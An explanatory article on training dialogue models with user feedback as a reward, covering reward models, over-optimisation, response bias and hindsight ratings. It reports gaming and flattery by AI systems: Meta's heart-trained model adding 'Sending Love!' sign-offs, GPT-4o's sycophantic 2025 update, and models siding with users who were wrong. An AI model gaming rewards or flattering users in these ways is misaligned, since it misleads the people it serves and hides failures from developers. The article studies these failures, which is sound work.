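# Using end-of-conversation user feedback as a reward signal in dialogue systems

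## How user feedback becomes a training signal

Many chatbots ask users for feedback. A user can give a reply a thumbs up or down, react to it with a heart, rate the whole conversation with stars when it ends, or write a comment. Developers can count these responses to see which version of a model users prefer. They can also train the model to get more positive feedback, in which case feedback from some users affects the replies that all users receive.

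A conversation is a sequence of turns, each consisting of one user message and the model's reply. A rating is a user's explicit judgment of one reply or the whole conversation. Implicit feedback is evidence of how satisfied a user is that a developer infers from behaviour, such as a rephrased request or a return the next day. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, the dialogue model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply given the conversation so far. The reward is the number that training adjusts the policy to increase.

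Suppose a shop accepts refund claims for 30 days after delivery, and on day 41 a customer asks the shop's assistant whether a claim is still possible. The correct answer is no. The assistant can say so plainly. It can also make the no easy to miss by softening it with an apology, a remark that late claims "can be difficult" and a warm goodbye, or it can wrongly say yes.

### The training loop

Training on user feedback goes round in four steps.

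1. Users talk to the current policy, and the developer stores the conversations.
2. Some users leave feedback. Most leave none.
3. The developer trains a reward model, a second model that takes in a conversation and a reply and puts out a number, to predict the feedback. The number might be the probability that a user who saw this reply would press thumbs-up.
4. The policy writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring replies likelier and the low-scoring ones less likely.

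The developer then releases the new policy to users and can start again.

The reward model is necessary because each click rates only one reply that one user saw, while training needs a score for every new reply the policy writes. The policy therefore trains on predictions of whether users would press thumbs up or thumbs down, rather than on their actual clicks.

User feedback is rarely the only reward signal used in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the trained model behaves.

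Developers also tend to hold the policy near its starting point. Write $x$ for the conversation so far, $y$ for a reply, $r$ for the reward model's score, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_0$ for the policy before training. A common version of the fourth step looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

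### Annotators and users

This loop is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an established method in which the developer ordinarily pays annotators to judge replies by written guidelines. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team fitted a reward model to the rankings so that the difference between two replies' scores gives the log odds that a contractor prefers the first. A difference of 0 means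 even odds, and a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model to write replies that scored higher. The contractors preferred a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The contractors who judged the replies agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that the contractors could misread what a prompt's writer wanted, because they had not written the prompts themselves.

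An annotator judging replies to the refund question can consult the shop's rules, and the guidelines can require that a false answer rank last, however pleasant it is. The customer asked because they do not know the rules, but they do know what they meant by the question and whether the reply dealt with it, both of which the annotator has to guess.

### Why developers want user feedback as well

Annotation is expensive and slow. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with deliveries spread over six weeks, and warns that buyers should expect to discard much of the early data. A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down costs almost nothing, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

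Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, based on their work at Meta, that trained annotators may have different priorities from everyday users. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the feedback that users give in their messages rather than through a button. They had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of the messages, users retried a request and included some feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. Only 1.25% of the messages were praise, so users seem to give feedback mostly when they still want something.

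Written feedback of this kind can point to faults that a model would otherwise leave in place. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked two models to revise replies that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it; the smaller one managed 53% and 26%. The results also cast doubt on replacing users with AI judges. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision in just 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's. These figures are rough, since another AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with human checkers. They also concern written complaints, which can give developers more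 detail than a thumbs-down, which shows only that something went wrong.

The remaining motive is commercial. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" as Google was catching up. Earlier reliance on such signals had increased the number of daily active users. According to the same Wall Street Journal story, the training of GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, used side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed users "millions of times a day". Schechner and colleagues wrote that prerelease versions trained heavily on user signals did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. People still liked the model better, which is valuable to a company that sells a consumer product.

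### What helps, what pleases and what people press

The case for user feedback conflates three quantities that can differ. Helpfulness is how well a conversation serves the user's needs, judged with knowledge of the relevant facts and outcomes. The user's opinion is what they would say about the conversation if asked as it ended. The click is the feedback button they actually press, if any.

For the refund question the three could rank the replies like this. The numbers of clicks are invented.

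| Reply | Helpfulness | Customer's opinion at the end | Thumbs-up per 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain no | First | Last | 10 |
| Softened no | Second | Second | 40 |
| Wrong yes | Last | First | 25 |

The plain no helps customers most, because they can stop there or look for another remedy. The softened no is true, but some customers will miss the point and file a claim anyway. The wrong yes leads all of them to file a claim that the shop will reject. But when the chat ends, no claim has been rejected yet, and the customer who heard yes is the happiest of the three.

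Whether users click thumbs-up also depends on the moment in the conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper from Meta, reports that users typically give a thumbs-up as the conversation closes, while saying thanks or good night, and often skip it when the model asks an early clarifying question. A softened reply that ends with a warm goodbye therefore comes when users tend to click, whereas a customer who was told yes may already have left to fill in the claim form without rating the reply.

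A reward model trained on these clicks would score the softened reply highest. Suppose the developer notices that most customers don't rate the chat and gets all of them to do so. The ratings now match customers' opinions far better, but the incorrect "yes" gets the highest score. Collecting more ratings doesn't make customers' opinions a better measure of helpfulness, and in this case it makes the outcome worse.

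### Four terms for what can go wrong

A proxy reward is a measurable reward that stands in for something the developer cannot measure directly. For example, a developer might use the predicted chance of a thumbs-up in place of helpfulness. Han and colleagues call heart reactions "practical proxies" and do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. An annotator's ranking is also a proxy, but its faults differ from those of user feedback.

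Over-optimisation means training on a proxy past the point where the thing it stands for stops improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI with a trick that avoided the cost of human labels. They let one large reward model play the part of the truth and called it the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimised policies against the smaller ones while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

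$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on such things as the size of the proxy model and the amount of data behind it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = a/b - 1$. Any training beyond that distance makes the policy worse by the gold standard.

More data eases the problem, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that the true gain available from $M$ comparisons grows at best with the square root of $\log M$. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises their upper bound by only about 40%, assuming every compared reply is relevant to every prompt. They conclude that developers should let the policy's distance from its starting point grow only in proportion to $\log M$.

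In both studies, the labels come from the gold reward itself, with some noise at most, so more data brings the proxy closer to the truth. The argument from scale fails when customers give a thumbs-up after wrongly being told yes. A hundred million of their ratings would produce a reward model that very accurately predicts how much customers like to hear yes, even when yes is the wrong answer.

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. When Meta trained a model to attract hearts, the most heavily optimised version began signing off with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", because farewells had often drawn hearts before. Many writers, including Aouad and colleagues, use "reward hacking" and "over-optimisation" interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish reward hacking, which is a behaviour, from over-optimisation, which is the falling curve that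 this behaviour can produce.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Lambert gives an extreme example from the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days. A user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", and the model treated this as a powerful insight. Milder forms appeal to many users. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people held short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the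 most useful advice.

An assistant that wrongly tells a customer yes may be sycophantic, or it may have misread the shop's rules, in which case it would give anyone the same wrong answer. A simple check is to ask the question again on behalf of someone who hopes for a no, such as a shop clerk who would rather not reopen the accounts. If the assistant tells the clerk no and the customer yes, it is fitting its answer to what the asker hopes to hear.

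## Choosing whom to ask, what to ask and when

Before the shop can train on its customers' opinions, it has to decide which customers to ask, what to ask them, and whether to ask after each reply, at the end of the chat or days later. Researchers who built telephone dialogue systems from the 1990s to the 2010s worked through most of these choices. Their systems did small jobs such as finding a train or a restaurant, so the researchers could often check what users reported against what had happened.

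### Thumbs, stars, questions and comments

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes one click, which makes it the easiest response to get, but it records only whether the user approved. Star ratings also record how strongly the user feels, but users interpret the scale differently. In *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021), programmers rated a "virtual assistant" on several five-point scales. The harshest rater gave an average score of 1.5 and the most generous 4.9. A developer can subtract each user's average before comparing conversations, but only for users who have rated several.

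A question about success, such as "did you get what you wanted?", directs users' attention to their goal rather than their mood. The answer can depend on the wording. A customer who was refused a refund would answer no to that question, but could truthfully answer yes if asked whether they found the information they were looking for. Comments carry the most detail, but a person or another model has to convert each one into a number before it can serve as a reward.

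Timing involves a similar trade-off. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) points out that a rating of the whole conversation cannot identify which turn satisfied or annoyed the user. A prompt after every reply can, but it interrupts the user and asks them to judge a clarifying question before they have seen its purpose. A prompt at the end covers the whole conversation but misses users who have already left. A prompt some days later reaches people who know how the advice turned out, though they may not answer.

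### PARADISE: ask for a while, then predict

One way to pester fewer users is to survey some and predict the opinions of the rest. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T proposed doing this in four steps.

1. People carry out set tasks, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan, and fill in a satisfaction survey.
2. The developer measures how well each dialogue achieved its task.
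3. The developer counts what each dialogue cost the user, for instance the number of utterances, or the number spent on repairing misunderstandings.
4. A linear regression finds the weights with which success and costs best predict the survey scores.

For success they used the kappa coefficient,

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)},$$

where $P(A)$ is the share of details (cities, times and so on) that came through correctly and $P(E)$ is the share that would have come through by chance. A $\kappa$ of 0 means no better than chance and a $\kappa$ of 1 means no errors. With $c_i$ for the costs, and $\mathcal{N}$ for rescaling each quantity to standard deviations from its mean, the model is

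$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i).$$

Walker and colleagues illustrated it with invented data on two train timetable systems. System A checked each detail with a separate yes-or-no question, while system B worked the detail into its next question and left the user to object. System A got more journeys right, with a $\kappa$ of 0.78 against 0.56, but its dialogues contained far more repairs. In a sample of 16 users, the regression on user satisfaction gave success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. System B therefore scored higher overall, at 0.44 against −0.44, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Because satisfaction sets the weights, a system that makes more errors can still score higher if it is less tedious to use.

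Once the developer has the weights, the surveys can stop. Walker and colleagues warned against applying the weights to other systems or tasks, and the method explained less of the variance in satisfaction on real data than the 92% in their invented example. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, which applied the method to a working train timetable system, explained 55%. *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* explained 42%, using only the number of user turns and the quality of speech recognition. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on calls between librarians and readers. Task success and dialogue costs alone predicted satisfaction poorly. Including the number of times the two people talked over each other while chatting about something else improved the prediction,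 presumably because it was a sign of rapport. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), PARADISE also cannot distinguish between different groups of users.

A recent application to a coding assistant is more worrying. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) had programmers use GitHub Copilot to judge whether a medical records system met privacy and security requirements. Measured against two experts' verdicts, Copilot's scored 0.38 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The programmers gave Copilot's verdicts an average of 3.27 out of 4, where 3 meant "agree". Short replies and proactive behaviour predicted satisfaction, and task success dropped out of the fitted model. With 21 candidate predictors and only 32 dialogues, the study cannot show that success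 makes no difference to users. Its advice to developers, "Do not optimize an agent against this function", still follows from the gap between ratings and accuracy.

### A bonus for success

Developers who trained telephone systems by reinforcement learning mostly used a simpler reward than PARADISE. With $N$ for the number of turns, it was

$$R = 20 \cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} - N,$$

where the indicator is 1 if the dialogue succeeded and 0 if it did not. A success in 6 turns earns 14, a success in 12 turns earns 8, and a failure in 6 turns earns −6. The policy thus learns to finish the job and to be quick about it.

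Deciding what counts as success is difficult. A researcher who assigns tasks can compare the dialogue with the task, but only real customers know their own goals, so the developer has to ask them.

For *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues recruited 252 people online, who made 2,960 calls over 24 days to a system that gave information about restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. At the end of each call, they pressed 1 if they believed they had completed their assigned task and 0 if not. The policy started from random behaviour and needed 680 calls to match one that the team had trained on a simulated user. The researchers then compared the keypresses with the assigned tasks.

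| Policy | Tasks fully completed | Callers reporting success | Reported success when the task was incomplete | Reported success when it was complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 36% | 26% | 80% |
| Learning from callers | 54% | 77% | 57% | 94% |
| Trained on a simulated user | 64% | 86% | 68% | 94% |

Callers easily noticed failure when the system behaved erratically, but mostly assumed it had succeeded when it behaved sensibly. The middle row implies that about a third of the policy's bonuses were for unfinished tasks.

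Part of this mismatch comes from the set tasks. A caller who forgets to request the postcode leaves the task incomplete, even though the system answered every question. Someone calling for their own needs is less likely to forget what to ask. But *Reward estimation for dialogue policy optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) gives further reasons to doubt the reports. Paid callers worry that an honest "no" will affect their pay. Real users often hang up as soon as they have what they need, and those who stay may say yes to be polite.

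In simulations by Gašić and colleagues, corrupting 30% of the rewards hurt the policy much more than garbling up to half of what the user said. Two years later, in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues let the policy learn only from calls in which the caller's report matched the record, which left 1,081 of 1,274 calls. The resulting policy reached 96.8% success with human users, against 93.5% for the better of two policies trained on simulated users. This filter works only when the researcher has set the task, so the shop could not use it.

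Without the filter, the shop could reward a wrong answer about a refund more than a correct one. A customer wrongly told yes reports success after one turn, which earns 19, while a customer who hears a plain no reports failure, which earns −1, if they take the feedback question to be about the refund.

### Predicting success and asking only when unsure

If callers' reports are unreliable and hard to get, a model might judge success in their place. In *Learning from Real Users* (2015), Su, Vandyke and colleagues trained a neural network to do this. They used dialogues with a simulated user, a program that picks a goal and states all of it, so that the outcomes were known. The network processes a dialogue turn by turn, taking as input what the user most probably meant, the system's estimate of what the user wants, what the system did and how many turns have passed. At the end it outputs the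 probability that the user received everything they asked for, and the system gets the bonus of 20 if that probability is above 0.5.

After training on 18,000 simulated dialogues, the network labelled over 93% of new ones correctly. Su and colleagues then used its labels to train a policy on 500 calls from paid callers. The policy did at least as well as one trained with the matching filter, which required about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones.

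A network of this kind reproduces the simulated user's errors about how people behave, and simulated users take a lot of work to build. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, instead learned from callers and asked them for feedback as little as possible. After each dialogue, the system went through four steps.

1. A network compressed the dialogue, whatever its length, into 64 numbers. Su and colleagues had trained this network on 8,565 earlier dialogues to reconstruct its own input, which requires no ratings.
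2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similar past cases and also estimates its own uncertainty, compared these numbers with the dialogues that callers had already rated. It produced a score $\mu$ with a variance $\sigma^2$, and from these a probability of success, $p = \Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. If $p$ lay between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asked the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" Otherwise it trusted the prediction.
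4. The answer or the prediction decided whether the dialogue earned the bonus, and the policy learned from the result. Any answer also joined the pool of rated dialogues.

For the first 50 calls the limits were wider, and at the start the system always asked. The formula makes the system ask about unfamiliar dialogues as well as doubtful ones. For example, if a dialogue scores 1.5 and the system has rated many similar ones, so that the variance is 0.1, $p$ is 0.92 and the system does not ask. If the score is the same but the dialogue is unlike any before it and the variance is 3, $p$ falls to 0.77 and the system asks. The Gaussian process also includes a noise term, so a single careless rating does not outweigh the ratings of similar dialogues.

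Su and colleagues trained three policies on 850 calls each. The system used callers' answers from 454 of the 2,550 calls, or 18%. Between calls 500 and 850, callers reported success 90.9% of the time, against 87.1% for policies that learned from every caller's answer as given. The difference was not significant earlier in training. The policies trained on fewer answers probably did better because the noise term smoothed out some of the callers' mistakes.

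In the 2,096 calls where the system relied on its prediction, callers reported 204 failures, and the model identified only 52% of them. About 98 calls that callers considered failures therefore earned the full bonus, while hardly any successes lost it. The system asks callers for feedback only when its prediction is uncertain, so nobody corrects its confident mistakes. A developer could limit this by also asking for feedback after a small random sample of calls with confident predictions.

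The comparison also measures success by callers' reports, so it shows that the method predicts those reports well, including where they are wrong. A refund chat in which the system wrongly says yes is short and smooth, much like a true success. The system would probably not ask the customer about it, and if it did, the customer would wrongly report success.

### Letting experts rate the interaction

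Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (2017), argued for rewarding interaction quality instead of task success. Interaction quality is a score from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied) that experts assign by going through recorded dialogues. They reasoned that task success reflects the system's view of the dialogue, while the user decides whether to come back. Expert scores were a compromise, because users' own satisfaction ratings vary widely from person to person.

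Three experts had scored each of 4,885 turns in 200 calls to a bus information line, and the median of the three became the label. Ultes and colleagues trained a model to predict the label from 16 signs of how smoothly the call was going, such as the confidence of the speech recogniser and the number of repeated questions. None of the signs concerns what the caller wanted. The prediction landed within one point of the experts' score 89% of the time. With $iq$ for the predicted score at the end of the call, the reward was

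$$R_{IQ} = 5\,(iq - 1) - N,$$

which has the same top value, 19, as the reward for success.

The two rewards can differ widely. In one call from their experiment, the caller wanted an expensive European restaurant. The system repeated its welcome message, then asked three times about the price range, and named a restaurant in the seventh turn. The task succeeded, so the old reward is $20-7=13$. The predicted interaction quality was 1, so the new reward is −7.

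In a trial with paid callers, policies trained on experts' scores of interaction quality succeeded as often as those trained on task success, and callers were slightly more satisfied with them. Policies trained on callers' six-point ratings succeeded about as often, and satisfaction was slightly higher still. For a simple restaurant line, the experts' scores therefore added little to what callers could supply themselves. However, using them avoided interrupting callers for ratings, and the 200 scored calls about buses could also be used for restaurants, hotels and laptops.

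The interaction quality reward led to less task success when the system often misunderstood users. In simulations where it misunderstood 15% of what users said, success in the Cambridge hotel task fell from 79% with the success reward to 66% with interaction quality. Ultes and colleagues suggest that a successful call full of misunderstandings gets a similar interaction quality score to a failed one, so the policy has less incentive to complete the task. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) narrowed the gap with a better predictor of interaction quality. At the highest noise level, average success across five tasks was 82%, compared with 83% for the success reward. The same paper found that earlier tests had overstated the predictors' performance because parts of the same call had appeared in both the training and the test data.

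On the refund question, this kind of reward would be the same for a correct "no" and a wrong "yes", provided both took one smooth turn. It would give the policy no incentive to tell customers either what they hope to hear or the truth.

### Who answers

All these methods assume that the developer gets an answer when it asks. With a feedback button, the user decides whether to answer, and satisfied and dissatisfied users may answer at different rates.

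Suppose 1,000 customers use a shop's assistant and 800 are satisfied. If 5% of the satisfied customers and 15% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the shop receives 40 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. It calculates an approval of 40/70, or 57%, when the true figure is 80%. With a million customers and the same response rates, it would still get 57%.

If the shop knew the two response rates, it could correct the figure by letting each rating stand for all the customers it represents. A thumbs-up would count for 1/0.05 = 20 customers and a thumbs-down for 1/0.15, or about 6.7:

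$$\frac{40/0.05}{40/0.05 + 30/0.15} = \frac{800}{800+200} = 80\%.$$

The shop can't calculate the response rate of satisfied customers without knowing how many customers were satisfied, which is what it wanted to find out. The 70 ratings are compatible with any number of satisfied customers from 40, if everyone who stayed silent was unhappy, to 970, if everyone who stayed silent was content. Meta's users left heart reactions at a rate of about 0.1%, so from the reactions alone we can infer almost nothing about what the other users thought.

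Developers can measure response rates for groups they can observe, such as new and returning customers, and use them to weight the ratings. This corrects the approval figure only if satisfied and dissatisfied customers within each group are equally likely to respond. It is better to choose a small number of customers at random and make a real effort to hear from all of them. With answers from 100 such customers, the shop's estimate would be within about 8 points of the truth 95% of the time. Showing the feedback button to a random sample is not enough, because those who see it still choose whether to press it.

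Unequal response rates also distort comparisons between two versions of a model. If a new version ends its chats with a warmer goodbye, satisfied customers might respond at 10% instead of 5%. The shop would then receive 80 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, and approval would rise from 57% to 73% although no customer is any happier. A policy trained to collect thumbs-up can raise approval in the same way, by getting more of the satisfied users to respond.

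The system's choice of when to ask can also bias the sample. A chatbot that asks mainly when it expects dissatisfaction will collect disproportionately negative feedback. The developer can correct for this by recording each conversation's probability of prompting a question and weighting the answers by the inverse. This requires every conversation to have had some chance of prompting a question, but in the scheme of Su and colleagues, cases where the system was confident had none.

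### Asking once the consequences are known

Even if every customer rated the chat honestly as it ended, the ratings would favour the wrong yes. The shop could wait two weeks and ask again. By then it has rejected the claims, so the customers who heard yes know that the assistant misled them, and some who heard no have found another remedy. But fewer people are likely to reply after a delay, and those with a grievance may be the most likely to do so. Other events, such as an encounter with a rude clerk, will have affected their opinion of the chat. The policy may also have changed in the meantime, so that the ratings apply to a version no longer in use.

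*RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome of following the assistant's advice before they rate it, instead of waiting for the real one. Training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF. The paper tested the method on three tasks in which the model acts as a consultant, and in experiments with people. Compared with training on immediate feedback, training on hindsight ratings significantly improved how well users fared, while their satisfaction stayed high. The paper also reports some evidence that the benefit carried over from one task to another.

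This is direct evidence that the timing of a feedback request can affect what a model learns, though it comes from advice whose consequences are easy to trace. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulated outcome may not capture situations that unfold over many stages. Ratings given in hindsight also depend partly on luck, since sound advice sometimes turns out badly and vice versa.

The simulation also has to be accurate. If the program that simulates the refund claim leaves out the 30-day limit, it will show the customer a successful claim, and the assistant's incorrect yes will get top marks even in hindsight. If the program includes the limit, the shop could use the same rule to check the assistant's answer directly. Hindsight ratings are therefore most useful when the outcome is predictable but its value depends on the person, as when a customer has to choose between a repair, a replacement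 and store credit.

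## What a rating measures compared with helpfulness

Even if every customer of the shop left an honest rating at a sensible moment, a thumbs-up could reflect several things at once, because the button records only an overall impression. Five of them are useful to separate in the refund chat.

1. The result: whether the customer got what they needed from the chat.
2. The tone: whether the assistant was warm, curt or long-winded.
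3. Agreement: whether the assistant took the customer's side, for example by accepting that a slow courier was to blame.
4. The news: the customer's relief or disappointment at the answer itself, however the assistant puts it.
5. What the customer could not check, such as whether the assistant had the deadline right.

What the customer could not check affects the rating indirectly, since people can only rate the result they believe they got. Write $r$ for the real result, $e$ for the customer's error about it, and $t$, $a$ and $n$ for tone, agreement and news. A rough model of the rating is then

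$$\text{rating} = w_r\,(r+e) + w_t\,t + w_a\,a + w_n\,n.$$

Helpfulness depends mainly on $r$. The weights $w$ differ between people and between tasks, so how well the same button measures helpfulness can vary from one kind of chat to another.

### Results that users can and cannot check

Users judge a reply's results best when they can test it immediately. They can paste a formula into a spreadsheet and check the total, but if they ask whether a lease clause is enforceable, they may not find out for years, if ever, whether the answer was right.

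To judge whether an assistant helped, even experts have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which they cannot observe. In early 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial to test how well software developers make this comparison. Willison reports that METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, took tasks from the developers' own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Walsh, in *The Perception Gap*, adds that there were 246 tasks of about two hours each, and that most developers chose the code editor Cursor Pro with the model Claude Sonnet.

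The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). At that rate, a task that needs 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and a developer with the average belief would think it would have taken about 149 minutes unaided.

These developers knew their own code well and could check the time, so they were better placed to judge the benefit than most chatbot users are. But they were not rating replies, and a developer might reasonably like a tool that makes the work less tiring even if it takes longer. The trial is therefore better evidence of how users estimate one benefit, speed, than of how they would rate a reply.

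METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, and the slowdown did not reappear. METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR distrusts the estimates because many developers declined to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and the speedup on those tasks may have been larger. It concludes that the tools of late 2025 probably did speed developers up.

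The 19% slowdown is therefore not a reliable estimate of AI's current effect on programming. The lesson about self-reports still holds, because developers reported a large speedup when AI was slowing them down and kept reporting large speedups when it was probably helping. In a survey from May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed. Looking back to March 2025, when the original trial was under way, respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. That doesn't contradict the trial, because the estimate was of value rather than speed, and the respondents were mostly different people doing different work. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, which METR suspects is because they had in mind the earlier gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured.

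Users can also miss things that are visible in the reply. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) studied chatbots that gave emotional support in different personas. Experts found clear differences in how the personas behaved, yet lay raters gave them similar scores for helpfulness and desirability. When asked to look for particular behaviours, the lay raters, by majority vote, caught only 60% of the endorsements that both experts had marked, although they correctly cleared 86% of the cases without one. A developer who wants to know how often a chatbot endorses what it shouldn't will have to count those endorsements separately, because the ratings barely reflect them.

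### Agreement and tone

Agreement is helpful when the user is right. For example, a patient who has correctly decided to see a doctor about a lump gains nothing from an assistant that argues. But people also like agreement when they are wrong, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the strength of this preference in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

One study found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did on questions seeking advice and descriptions of doubtful behaviour. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

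Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States followed. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In the other, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a model for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of the affirming reply compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

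| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality of the reply | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants thought more highly of the affirming reply, even though it left them less willing to apologise. They also trusted the affirming model more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

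The experiment that varied tone helps separate the effect of tone from that of agreement. Some participants read a warm, informal reply and others a neutral, machine-like one with the same content. Warmth made no significant difference to how participants rated the reply's quality or how strongly they believed they were in the right. Developers therefore can't expect to fix sycophancy by making a model sound less warm. Tone may matter more for voluntary clicks, which at Meta often came with a friendly goodbye, than for ratings from people who agreed to take a survey. A kind tone is also sometimes part of being helpful, for instance when it keeps a customer reading long enough to learn about another remedy.

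In the experiment on the stated source, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply. Participants rated the same text 0.64 points higher for quality when they thought it came from a person, but it had no more influence on their judgment of the quarrel. A low rating therefore doesn't guarantee that the user has discounted the advice.

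The study's senior author, Dan Jurafsky, told Stanford (2026) that users are aware that models flatter them. They seem worse at spotting it in their own conversations. In the paper's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

The 0.46-point gap in the live chats is between two biased models, and an honest model might lose fewer points. The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. A crowd had agreed that the criticism was deserved in the imagined quarrels, but nobody had judged the real quarrels, which the researchers had chosen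 to be ambiguous. Some participants may have been right to rate the critical model lower.

Even a small difference in ratings can matter in training if it is consistent. Half a point is hardly noticeable in one person's answers, but it can determine which model a developer keeps if they choose the one with the higher average.

### Good news and bad news

A response can agree or disagree with the user's opinions and conduct, and it can also bring good or bad news about the user's situation. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the answer "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user but is still welcome. News can also disappoint users without contradicting them, as when a customer who has no view on the refund deadline learns that it has passed.

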